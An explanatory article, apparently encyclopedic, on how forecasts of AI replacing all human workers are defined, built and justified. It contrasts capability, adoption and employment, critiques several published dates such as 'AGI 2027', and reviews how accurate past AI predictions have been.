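# Forecasting when AI could replace all human workers: methods and their justification

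## What does it mean to date the replacement of all human workers?

Forecasts of when artificial intelligence (AI) could replace all human workers estimate when machines will be able to do everything that people now do for pay. AI researchers, economists, technology companies and professional forecasters publish these estimates, usually as a single year. Their dates lie decades apart, partly because they use similar names for different events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), concludes that definitions account for part of the disagreement, but that people who share a definition and look at the same data still often reach very different conclusions. Settling the definitions will therefore not end the disagreement, but it does show which forecasts are about the same event.

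### Capability, adoption and employment

"Replacement" can mean that AI is able to do all the work, that firms have adopted it for all the work, or that human employment has ended. Sarma and colleagues similarly distinguish when a capability first exists (probably inside the company that built the system), when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it begins to measurably affect productivity or labour markets. The end of all human employment would come much later than the third of these, if it came at all. Computer scientists tend to forecast capability and economists tend to forecast economic effects, so a researcher who predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI, loosely an AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work) by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right.

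Regulation, cost and the reorganisation of firms can all delay the use of an AI that is already able to do a job. Employment also depends on more than adoption. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) breaks the case for mass unemployment into three premises: AI will be able to complete the vast majority of tasks in most white-collar professions, employers will prefer it and lay people off, and new jobs will not make up for the old ones. Someone can accept the first premise and still reject the third. In Tawil's stylised example, a shop replaces four cashiers with four kiosks and one employee to oversee them. The shop still employs one person, and total employment falls only if the economy does not produce enough other work for the people displaced. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* has separate axes for adoption and displacement, and one of its scenarios combines solid adoption with comparatively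 weak displacement.

People can also agree about the technology but disagree about its consequences. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) surveyed US adults and staff of the AI company Anthropic to find out whether people disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve or about how that improvement turns into economic change.

AI must be able to do all work before it can replace all workers, but some workers can lose their jobs sooner. A firm can lay off translators because AI handles translation, years before any machine can rewire a house.

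### What the definitions cover

Most published forecasts are about capability, which they define in different ways. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) belongs to a survey series, begun in 2016, that asks researchers about both high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which is defined in terms of tasks, and full automation of labour (FAOL), which is defined in terms of occupations. The Forecasting Research Institute has its own definition of AGI for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of experts and practised forecasters whom it questions regularly. That definition appears in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026). The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, uses the term Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues,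 2026) gives the current definition.

| Term | What AI must be able to do | Physical work | Cost | Actual use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Every task, unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers | Included | Below human cost | Not required |
| FAOL | Every occupation, unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers | Included | Below human cost | Not required |
| LEAP's AGI | Outperform a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Excluded | Running cost up to five times that of equivalent human labour | Must be on sale; nobody need have adopted it |
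| TED-AI | Better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | Apparently excluded: the authors equate it with automating all white-collar work | No limit in the short definition | Not required |

For both HLMI and FAOL, Grace and colleagues told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption" and to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as acceptance as a jury member. FAOL is slightly looser than the table suggests, because it only requires that machines *could be built* for each occupation. The review by Sarma and colleagues, which was largely drafted by language models and checked by researchers, describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment too, but the survey's wording contradicts this. Grace and colleagues concede that some respondents may have made the same mistake. As defined, the two events nearly coincide, because an occupation consists of tasks.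 Yet researchers in the latest round put them 56 years apart (2042 for HLMI, 2098 for FAOL), according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report.

Even the label HLMI has had more than one meaning. Sarma and colleagues quote a definition from Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom's survey, published in 2016, that requires machines only to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. A forecast of when machines will meet that definition is not evidence about when they will be able to do every task.

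LEAP's definition of AGI sets a demanding standard for office work, but an AI could meet it without being able to replace all human workers. The definition leaves out manual labour and up to a tenth of the non-physical tasks in each occupation, so an AI could meet it before any occupation had become fully automatable. An AI could also meet it while costing several times as much as the people it outperformed, in which case few employers would have a reason to switch. The institute asked panelists whether, and then when, more than half the panel would agree that such a system existed, rather than asking directly when it would exist. A footnote on the same page paraphrases the definition as beating "top human performance" on "the vast majority" of non-physical tasks, which raises the standard of performance and makes the share of tasks less precise.

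The definition of TED-AI has also changed. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defined it as an AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all *cognitive* tasks. Lifland and colleagues now write "better than" and drop "cognitive", though their comment about white-collar work suggests that they still mean desk jobs. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that the forecasters had never defined "virtually" precisely. The objection is fair, and it applies equally to "the vast majority of cognitive tasks", the range over which AI must reach human-level ability in the common definition of AGI reported by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities.

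### Why "all" matters

If AI takes over tasks that used to fill 90% of working time and needs no human supervision, and people do the remaining 10% at their old speed, each worker can produce ten times as much. In general, if *s* is the share of working time that AI takes over, output per worker rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*), which is ten at 90%, a hundred at 99%, and grows without limit as *s* approaches 100%. To keep every worker busy, customers would have to buy ten times as much at 90% and a hundred times as much at 99%. At 100%, no growth in demand would create a need for workers, because no part of production depends on them. The step from 99% to 100% therefore affects employment more than the steps from 0% to 90% and from 90% to 99%, although it covers the smallest share of tasks.

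How many workers AI can replace also depends on how the tasks it can do are spread across occupations. If AI can do every task in 90% of occupations, it can replace everyone in them, but it can't fully replace anyone if it can do only 90% of the tasks in each occupation.

Software development already shows that AI can do a high share of the work and still be far from doing all of it. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Anthropic reported in November 2026 that its AI model Claude had written more than 90% of the code the company was merging into its codebase. Anthropic also put more than 90% of its AI research and development work at or above AL3 ("AI collaborates") on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). Writing code is only one part of that work, and collaboration still involves a person.

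Ability is a matter of degree. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) reports over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of AI performance on more than 6,000 text-based tasks, drawn from a US government catalogue of occupations. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, models succeeded roughly 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70% by the third quarter of 2025. The paper's projection for later years covers "most text-based tasks at minimally sufficient quality". A forecaster who dates the automation of *all* work has to choose a success rate and a standard of quality, and a stricter choice gives a later date.

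Full automation arrives only when the slowest task is automated, so its probability by any year can be no higher than that of the task least likely to be automated by then. It may be much lower. If ten hard tasks each have a 90% chance of being automated by 2050, and those chances are independent, the chance that all ten are automated by then is about 35% (0.9^10). If a single breakthrough would automate all ten together, the chance stays at 90%. The probability of full automation therefore depends on whether the hard tasks share an obstacle.

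Nobody knows which tasks will be automated last. When Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers to name an occupation likely to be among the last, 91 answers fell under computing and mathematics, 77 under the life, physical and social sciences, 56 under healthcare practitioners and technical staff, and 49 under management. The respondents may have seen most clearly what is hard about work like their own. Tawil expects therapists, judges, construction workers and food service workers to be safe for the immediate future, and gives three obstacles to full automation: the difficulty of robotics, rules that protect licensed professions, and a preference for humans in some roles. The difficulty of robotics limits what machines can do, but licensing rules limit adoption, so they would not delay HLMI or FAOL.

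### A forecast as a probability distribution

A forecaster who is unsure of the date spreads probability over a range of years. This is usually expressed as a cumulative distribution, which gives the probability that the event will have happened by each year. The median date is the year when this probability reaches 50%, meaning the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened by then. The years when it reaches 10% and 90% mark early and late possibilities.

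A forecaster might give a 10% chance that AI will be able to do all human work by 2028, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2100. One newspaper could report that AI could replace every worker by 2028, another that the forecaster expects this around 2040, and a third that human workers may still be needed in 2100. All three would be describing the same forecast. The forecast also implies a 40% chance that the event happens between 2028 and 2040, a 40% chance that it happens in the six decades after that, and a 10% chance that it happens later or never.

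Some forecasting methods leave no room for the possibility that AI never replaces all human workers. Grace and colleagues asked each respondent for three pairs of year and probability, and fitted a gamma distribution to them. Its cumulative curve always rises toward 100%, so the fitted forecast treats the event as certain in the long run. The Forecasting Research Institute instead asked how likely AGI is before 2100, and then in which year it would come *if* it came by then. The second answer is easy to misread as an overall median. If someone gives a 60% chance before 2100 and a median of 2050 if it comes by then, their chance by 2050 is half of 60%, or 30%, and their overall median is well after 2050. Someone who gives the event less than a 50% chance of ever happening has no median date.

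In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) advises against reducing a survey to its median year and recommends giving at least two points on the probability curve. He also recommends showing the range of individual answers, because a combined curve hides it. If half a group is sure of 2030 and the other half is sure of 2090, the average curve suggests moderate uncertainty even though every member is certain.

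### Conditions and lead time

Many forecasts are conditional. Grace and colleagues asked about HLMI on the assumption that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", but attached no such condition to FAOL. Lifland and colleagues assume "no substantial deliberate slowdown", and an earlier post from the AI Futures Project gave dates conditional on going as fast as is technically feasible. A reader who ignores the condition will usually get a date that is too early. If a forecaster gives a 50% chance by 2040 without a slowdown and 20% with one, and thinks a slowdown is 40% likely, the unconditional chance is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 20%, or 38%. Two people who agree on every technical point can still give different unconditional forecasts if only one of them expects governments to intervene.

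Lead time is the time between making a forecast and the predicted date. If the invented forecaster spoke in 2026, the three points have lead times of two, fourteen and seventy-four years. Lead time is measured from when people answer, which can be well before the results are published. Researchers filled in the latest round of the survey in December 2024, as Portfolio notes, and the results came out in September 2026. A long lead time gives people more time to prepare, but they also have to wait longer to find out whether the forecast was any good.

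### The families of method

Grace and colleagues write that there are no established methods for making such judgements well, so forecasters have to combine several noisy ones. Expert surveys and forecasting panels pool the judgements of AI researchers or practised forecasters. Base-rate methods start from a reference class, a set of similar past cases such as earlier inventions, and work out how often such events happen in a given span of years. Computing-power models estimate how much computation an AI would need to match human work, often by comparison with the brain, and project when developers will have that much. Trend extrapolation extends a measured series, such as the length of tasks AI can complete, to a level the forecaster equates with human ability. Milestone models divide the path into stages and estimate how long each will take. The stages might be an Automated Coder, which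 a company would rather keep than its human coders, and then a Superhuman AI Researcher, which it would choose over the best human researchers.

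## Why is a date without a method hard to justify?

Surveys, base rates and models all derive a range of dates from evidence in steps that other people can examine. Many of the best-known dates for the end of human work come with few or no such steps, so readers have little basis for judging them until the year arrives.

### The five parts of a stated method

Suppose that at the end of 2026 a forecaster says AI will be able to do all office work by the end of 2030. She explains that AI will reach that point once it can complete tasks about 4,000 times as long as those it completes now, which takes 12 doublings (2^12 = 4,096). That length has lately doubled every four months, so 12 doublings take 48 months. She thinks the doubling time could be anywhere from three to seven months, which puts the date between the end of 2029 and the end of 2033. She also assumes that no government restricts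 the supply of chips.

Her account has the five parts of a stated method:

1. The event: AI is able to do all office work.
2. The evidence: measurements of how long a task AI can complete, and of how fast that length has grown.
3. The rule that leads from the evidence to a date: 12 doublings at four months each.
4. The uncertainty: three to seven months per doubling.
5. The conditions: no restriction on chips.

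The forecast could still be a bad one. The figure of 4,000 may be little more than a guess, and office work may be hard for AI for reasons unrelated to task length. But a critic can point out these problems and work out what date would follow from a different assumption. A critic can't do that with a date published without a stated method. Most forecasters supply one or two of the five parts, and the press then drops some of those.

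### Five published dates

Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, told the *Financial Times* in February 2026 that AI would be able to do most professional tasks within 12 to 18 months (between February and August 2027). As evidence, he said that many software engineers already used AI to write most of their code. But a computer can test code by running it and can't test a legal opinion that way, so he would need a separate argument to extend his forecast from coding to other professions. The forecast is also vague, because "most" could mean 51% of tasks or 99%, and employers would need far more people for the same output at 51% than at 99%. Suleyman gave no probability for this range, so readers can't tell whether a date of 2029 would surprise him.

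Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, offers more of a mechanism. On the podcast *The Diary of a CEO* he predicted 99% unemployment, which Mint, an Indian newspaper, reported as a warning about 2030. In Mint's account, AGI could arrive as early as 2027 and the labour market could collapse three years later, because no employer will pay a person to do what a $20 subscription can do. Yampolskiy put humanoid robots "maybe 5 years behind". If AGI arrives in 2027 and robots follow five years later, they would arrive in 2032, so the 2030 date works for physical labour only if the five years run from the interview. The cost argument is a good reason to expect fast adoption once AGI exists, but not to expect AGI by 2027. Yampolskiy also argues that AI will do any new jobs that replace the old ones, which follows only if AI can do everything.

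A timeline that went viral in February 2026 gives a separate year for each occupation. Kanchwala (2026), in *Doctors, Soldiers, Teachers, Lawyers*, traces it to Ben Sigman's book *Bitcoin One Million*. It lists coders in 2028, drivers and teachers in 2029, doctors and artists in 2030, lawyers and factory workers in 2031, surgeons in 2032 and soldiers in 2033. The article's headline describes these jobs as vanishing, but Sigman's dates are for "technical capability", and he adds that regulation and culture may delay adoption. He doesn't keep to this distinction, because his entry for 2029 has 12 million drivers out of work, which is a claim about employment.

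The kind of event Sigman dates also changes from one occupation to the next. The year for doctors is when AI diagnoses better than physicians do, although diagnosis is only part of a doctor's job, and the year for teachers is when AI tutors become available at scale. The timeline, as it circulated, contains no rule for putting surgeons exactly one year after lawyers. Kanchwala cites layoffs that make the projections "harder to dismiss", among them nearly 55,000 job cuts that employers attributed to AI in 2025, which were under 5% of the year's 1.17 million layoffs. These cuts are evidence about what employers are doing, or say they are doing, but they don't help to date robotic surgery.

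Press coverage distorted Tao Lin's forecast the most. In November 2026 Lin, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, told Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, that he expected "broadly superhuman AI" in about 1.3 years. He meant AI at least as good as the best expert in almost every field, from programming to film-making and politics, according to Indulgexpress' *Will humans become permanently unemployable?*. The trade publication People Matters ran the story as *Anthropic researcher warns superhuman AI could make humans permanently unemployable by 2027*, a headline that attaches his date for a capability to the loss of all jobs.

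Lin had rejected that reading in the interview, answering no when Palisade asked whether people would lose their work for good within the next 15 months, as Infobae's *Un investigador de Anthropic advierte que casi todos los humanos van a* (2026) reports. He expects a large gap between when AI can replace everyone and when it does, because companies will first have to develop better robots and then build enough of them. He expects people to lose their present jobs, move briefly into other occupations, and only later become unemployable. IBTimes UK's *'Human Employment Will Go Away'* adds that the forecast is Lin's own, not Anthropic's.

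So Lin defined his event and distinguished capability from employment. Infobae also reports that he expects people to be able to leave an AI alone to go on creating smarter ones within a year, which hints at his reasoning. The press accounts contain no calculation behind the 1.3 years, no probability, and no estimate of the gap between AI being able to do the work and AI replacing workers, which is the number a worker would most want to know. The decimal suggests more precision than Lin probably intended, since 1.3 years from mid-November 2026 is early March 2028, but he described it as the end of 2027.

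Of the five dates, the one given with the least detail appears in State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027*, the forecasting page of an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich. The whole forecast, published in October 2026, reads "AGI 2027." Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Can anyone grade the AGI 2027 forecast?"), found only one reason for it on the review's website, which is that AI is progressing very fast. There is plenty of evidence for that. Benaich (2026), in *The State of AI Report 2026*, points out that benchmarks meant to last for years are approaching their ceilings within months, and that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's measured model research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. He also writes that nobody has yet demonstrated sustained, fully autonomous self-improvement. But fast progress alone isn't enough to justify a date. A reader would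 also need to know how much progress is still required, which can't be measured without a definition of AGI.

### What would count as success

Benaich's team usually takes more care. The State of AI Report's rules require each forecast to have a named event, a threshold and a deadline, and the next year's edition grades it as a hit, a partial or a miss, with a reason. The team does not edit the wording afterwards. The other eight forecasts for 2027 mostly follow these rules. For example, one predicts that Visa or Mastercard will introduce a rule on who is liable for purchases made by AI agents, and at the end of 2027 anyone will be able to look up whether they did. Lee rates some of the eight as hard to grade, because it is unclear who would decide whether, say, an autonomous AI team had "beaten" a human-led one. He considers only "AGI 2027" impossible to grade. By the deadline, some people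 will say that AGI has arrived and others that it is far away, and neither group will be able to prove the other wrong.

The authors have graded 69 forecasts they made between 2018 and 2025, counting 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. That is 48% if only full hits count, and 57% if a partial counts as half. Most of the forecasts concerned unusual events, so comparing these rates with a coin toss would be unfair. However, the authors were grading their own work, and some of their grades are generous. In 2021 they predicted that a small hybrid model would match the best result on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, with a tenth of the parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They scored this a hit because a model reached 89.53%, against the record of 90.88%, with about a fifth of the parameters. That model met neither condition, and under the authors' own rules, a forecast that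 comes close to a threshold without crossing it is a partial.

An outsider can catch this only because the forecast contained numbers. Numbers also make a miss more informative. For 2026, the authors had predicted that a major retailer would report more than 5% of its online sales from purchases by AI agents, and that spending on advertising aimed at such agents would reach $5 billion. People did start to shop through agents, but the authors found no evidence that either figure had been reached, so they scored the forecast as a miss. Lee calls it the most useful of the year's forecasts because it shows that shopping through agents has begun but is still small. In 2018, by contrast, the authors had predicted that deep learning would "continue to dominate the discussion". They scored that forecast as partly correct and admitted that it was not entirely clear how to evaluate it.

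Most of the misses were errors of timing rather than direction. In 2023 the authors predicted that somebody would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model. They had to score this as a miss a year later, although it came true soon after. They accept the penalty, writing that "a forecast that cannot be wrong on time is not a forecast." "AGI 2027" gives a deadline but doesn't specify an event, so nobody can score it as a miss when the deadline passes.

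### News and disagreement

A forecast is more useful if people can revise it as they learn more. The forecaster who reached "end of 2030" by counting 12 doublings can recalculate if doublings slow to seven months. Twelve of them would take 84 months, which moves her date to the end of 2033. If the slowdown starts only after a year, when three doublings are done, the other nine take 63 months and her date moves to early 2033. A colleague who took the same date from a survey of AI researchers might not need to change it, because the researchers may have already expected the slowdown or based their answers on something else. He would have to wait for another survey. If a third person says "end of 2030" without giving a reason, nobody can tell whether the slowdown should change the date.

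Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) revised their own work in this way in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. *AI 2027*, a scenario they helped write in 2025, depicts AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) during 2027. In February 2026 they compared its numerical predictions with events and found progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, this transition would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. They also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which would delay it further, not counting any speed-up from AI doing the research. By July, with more data, their preliminary estimate of the pace had risen to about 75%.

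New evidence can test a measurable forecast very quickly. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026*, a forecaster recalls predicting in mid-January 2026 how long a software task AI would be able to complete by the end of the year. By early March, the prediction already looked too conservative. The forecaster had also predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal. They thought for a while that events had refuted this too, but then found the matter more ambiguous than it had seemed.

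A method also helps readers see where two forecasters disagree. Lee reports that in April 2026 Kokotajlo put his median date for an Automated Coder in mid-2028 and Lifland put his in mid-2030. They use the same definition and have published their calculations, so a reader can look for the assumption that accounts for the two-year gap. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus predicts that AGI will not arrive in 2026 or 2027, apparently the opposite of "AGI 2027". If Benaich has a loose definition in mind and Marcus a strict one, both could look at the same AI in December 2027 and claim to have been right. Sceptical dates need a method as much as optimistic ones do, and Marcus does give reasons, such as the unreliability of language models and diminishing returns from making them larger. He also mentions the Marcus-Brundage tasks, a list of test tasks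 on which AI had done poorly. His reasons reflect AI as it was at the end of 2025, and a reader can check whether they still hold.

"AGI by 2027" can come with a method. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, reached that date in his essay *Situational Awareness* by adding up separate sources of AI progress. Other people have since checked his arithmetic source by source. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, grades eight of his major predictions: three on track, one clearly wrong (that open-source models would fade), two open and two too early to judge. The post also lists what evidence would reverse each verdict. Benaich's review gives "AGI 2027" without a method, so nobody can check it in these ways.

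### Targets and sales pitches

The Indian Express reports that OpenAI says it is making strong progress toward having an AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment research by March 2028. That date is a target, and a company can sensibly set a target it expects to miss. Its managers might choose a date they think they have a 30% chance of meeting because they expect it to focus everyone's effort. Someone who mistakes that target for a median forecast will think the managers see a 50% chance of meeting it.

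OpenAI's target is still evidence, because the company knows its own plans and can direct staff and chips toward the goal, which makes success more likely. To turn the target into a forecast, a reader would need to know what the system must be able to do, who will judge whether it can, and how often OpenAI has met similar targets. Even then, the forecast would be about an AI researcher and would not cover other workers, such as nurses or electricians.

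A date can also help sell something. Microsoft sells the kind of AI that Suleyman was describing, and the essay that launched Benaich's report names several AI companies he invests in. Palisade published Lin's interview on 15 November, four days before Anthropic's shares began trading, and Anthropic's pay arrangements include equity, as IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Own AI Safety Researcher Warns Almost All Humans Will Become 'Permanently* points out. The importance of these interests is easy to overstate. Lin used the interview to ask AI companies to cut the pace of their research to about a quarter, which someone trying to attract investors would be unlikely to do. (His 1.3 years presumably assume that the companies won't slow down. If progress slowed in proportion, 1.3 years would become 5.2, and the date would move to early 2032.) A motive doesn't make a forecast wrong, but it gives readers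 a reason to examine the argument. When a date comes without an argument, people guess at motives instead.

### The case for unexplained judgment

Experienced people are often right without being able to explain how they know. A strong chess player sees a good move before working out why it is good. Someone who has spent years training AI models may similarly sense what the next one will do.

There is some evidence for this in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), which compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have excellent records in predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better, but their forecasts were still too slow. The leaders of AI companies, who are among the people the public most suspects of hype, were slightly too optimistic but came closer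 than the superforecasters. Todd thinks anyone who expected the leaders' six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done well. His own projection, which explicitly extrapolated trends, was too slow.

Insiders may also have evidence they can't publish. After METR investigated how Anthropic uses AI in its own research, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the public report, because it considered the material commercially sensitive and feared it would help others go faster. An employee who has seen such material may have excellent reasons for a date but not be allowed to share them.

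A formal model can make a guess look like a measurement. The forecaster with 12 doublings could just as easily have said nine or 15. With nine doublings of three and a half months, her date is August 2029, and with 15 doublings of five months it is March 2033. "End of 2030" looks exact only because she chose one number for each input. Forecasters make such choices even when the data are public. Lifland and Kokotajlo got their figure of about 65% by averaging over categories of prediction. Averaging over the individual predictions gave them 75%, and taking the median of those gave 84%. They explain why they prefer the first figure, but a reader who saw only "65%" would not know that other methods gave higher ones.

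Lee also defends leaving AGI undefined. There is no agreed definition, and whoever picks one largely settles the answer, since a strict definition gives a late date and a loose one may mean AGI is already here. Lee argues that it could be more honest not to pick one. Lee also suggests that "AGI 2027" was more a flourish for the review's tenth anniversary, which falls in 2027, than a serious measurement. The second point seems right, but then people should not quote the date as a forecast. The first is weaker, because without a stated definition each reader picks one without noticing. Benaich could have given one date for a loose definition and another for a strict one.

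Whether to trust an intuition depends on how the person acquired it. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of judgment, while another psychologist, Gary Klein, had studied firefighters who made good decisions without comparing alternatives. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must be regular enough for some signs to predict what happens next, and people must have learned those signs through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Firefighters and intensive care nurses can meet both conditions, but long-range political forecasters meet neither. Kahneman and Klein also warn that confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is sound.

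Lin and Suleyman meet this test better on some questions than on others. AI progress over a few months has been fairly regular, and the people who build models find out quickly whether they guessed right. Anthropic alone finished training three internal models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express. An employee's hunch about the next model may therefore deserve weight, which fits Todd's finding about company leaders. But nobody has practiced predicting the replacement of all human workers, because it has never happened, and a forecaster would get feedback only once, too late to learn from it. Lin's work also gives him no special knowledge of how fast factories can build robots or how employers and governments will react. His judgment that there is a big gap between capability and replacement is plausible because he gave a reason that anyone can assess.

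The State of AI Report's record hints at the same divide. In an analysis of its forecasts up to 2024, which gave half credit for partly correct ones, the report scored 75% on what the AI industry would do but only 38% on investment and 38% on geopolitics. The samples are small, with ten forecasts about the industry and four each about investment and geopolitics, and the report's 67% on policy does not fit the pattern. Its accuracy has also not visibly improved over eight rounds of yearly feedback, as it scored 75% on its 2019 forecasts and 45% on its 2025 forecasts.

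Todd's result has limits too. When progress is fast, people who always predict fast progress look skilful, and 18 months is too short to distinguish them from people with real knowledge. His rule of thumb also comes from predictions about the next few months. If it were extended to Lin's 1.3 years, it would put broadly superhuman AI anywhere between early 2028 and autumn 2030, and it would give no date for the end of human employment.

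Secrecy can justify withholding the evidence behind a forecast and perhaps part of the method that produced the date. But an insider could still define the event, give a probability for each of several years and state the conditions the forecast depends on, without revealing anything about how a model works. Others could then score the forecast later and decide how far to trust the next one.

An unexplained date can still be evidence. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will match the best experts in almost every field by the end of 2027. She then hears Lin's forecast, and believes someone in his position is twice as likely to make it if it will come true as if it won't. Her odds rise from 1:9 to 2:9, a probability of about 18%. If she thinks he would have said the same thing either way, she should stay at 10%. How far she should move depends on that factor of two, and the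 best way to estimate it is from the results of earlier forecasts by similar people, which requires forecasts clear enough to score.

### Unjustified is not the same as false

Ten commentators could each name a different year from 2027 to 2036 and give no reasons. If AI becomes able to do all human work in that decade, one of them will be right. But that forecast will be no better justified than the other nine, and nobody could have picked it out in advance. A well-justified forecast can also be wrong. The forecaster with 12 doublings will be wrong if the doublings slow down, and anyone who gives a median date thinks there is about a 50% chance that the event will come later.

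Showing that Lin or Suleyman gave no adequate method therefore removes a reason to believe in 2027, but it is not evidence for a later date such as 2040. An employer who dismisses "12 to 18 months" because Suleyman never defined "most" still has to decide how likely it is that AI will be able to do her accountants' work by then. If she thinks the probability is low, she needs evidence for that, just as Suleyman needed evidence for a high one.

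## How accurate have long-range technology forecasts been?

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do. In 1985 no machine could drive a taxi or clean a house. Simon made clear that he was predicting what machines would be able to do, and he argued in the same book that automation was compatible with full employment. He had some evidence for his prediction, because in the 1950s he and Allen Newell had helped write programs that proved theorems in logic and solved puzzles. But he had no measure of what share of human work such programs could do or how fast that share was growing, so his evidence supported twenty years no better than ten or sixty. He also gave no range of dates.

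People who doubt that anyone can forecast technology decades ahead often quote Simon, and people who disagree cite impressively accurate forecasts. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a review for the funder Open Philanthropy, complains that most arguments on both sides are anecdotes like these. To measure accuracy, researchers have to collect forecasts without choosing them for how they turned out.

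### Predictions about AI since 1950

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, used a collection of 257 predictions about AI that two researchers at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit concerned with advanced AI, had found by searching the literature back to 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year. He took the midpoint if the author gave a range, the 50% year if the author gave probabilities, and the median answer if the source was a survey. For phrases such as "within forty years", he had to decide whether the author meant a range, which would put the date twenty years away, or a deadline, which would put it forty years away.

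The predicted dates were often fifty years apart, and seven of them fell after 2100. Armstrong and Sotala labelled 62 predictions as expert and 33 as non-expert, and found that the two groups looked alike. Of the expert predictions, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 (39%) of the non-expert ones. One explanation for this cluster is that twenty years is close enough to make a researcher's work seem important, and far enough away that nobody can prove the researcher wrong in mid-career. Armstrong and Sotala also tested a rival theory, that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's lifespan, only 12 put AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

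Armstrong and Sotala's (2012) comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a misread spreadsheet. Grace (2016) found in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the column they thought showed who was an expert actually recorded how each person had arrived at the prediction. The 62 "experts" were the entries marked "expert authority", which seems to have meant either that an expert had relied on intuition or that a non-expert had relied on experts. Five people, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake, so their finding is not evidence that experts predict AI as badly as non-experts.

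Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who had made them, though he called the data "incredibly sparse". Researchers working on AGI put it 10 to 25 years ahead in 54% of their predictions, futurists in 47%, other AI researchers in 27% and everyone else in 13%. The clustering therefore remains after the correction, but it is strongest among AGI researchers and futurists. Everyone else put AI more than 75 years away in half of their predictions, compared with 8% for AGI researchers. That gap may reflect who enters the field more than what people learn in it, since someone who expects AGI soon has more reason to work on it.

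Human-level AI had not arrived, so Armstrong and Sotala could not measure how far off most of the predicted dates were. They found that 15 predictions whose dates had already passed had lead times similar to the rest, and thought newer predictions might therefore suffer from the same errors. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because failed predictions will have fairly short lead times whatever reasoning produced them. A prediction made in 1970, for example, could only have failed by 2012 if it gave a date less than 42 years ahead. The disagreement between forecasters is better evidence of inaccuracy, because dates fifty years apart can't all be nearly right.

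People who publish predictions may also be unrepresentative of their field. In the 1970s the computer scientist Donald Michie surveyed about ten times as many people as are known to have made individual public predictions before 1980. Most of his respondents apparently did not expect human-level AI by 2014, so Simon's optimism was probably not typical of his field. Under Armstrong's rules, a whole survey counts as one prediction, the same as a single author's forecast.

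### How to judge a vague forecast

Forecasts about other technologies provide more outcomes to check, but somebody has to judge whether each forecast came true. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they considered "very likely" by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had a panel judge the list. The panel rated fewer than half of the forecasts as good and timely, but about 80% of those on computers and communication as correct. If "very likely" meant a probability of at least 80%, Kahn and Wiener were far too confident overall but about right on computers and communication.

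Whether a panel marks a forecast as correct depends on how generously it reads the wording. Muehlhauser cites a forecast from 1964 that by 2000 automation would have advanced "from many menial robot services to sophisticated, high-IQ machines". A judge could mark this as correct because the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, or as wrong because robots still did little housework in 2000. Suppose that out of 100 forecasts, 40 are clearly right, 30 are clearly wrong and 30 are too vague to settle. A judge who counts the vague forecasts as right will report an accuracy of 70%, one who counts them as wrong will report 40%, and one who discards them will report 57%.

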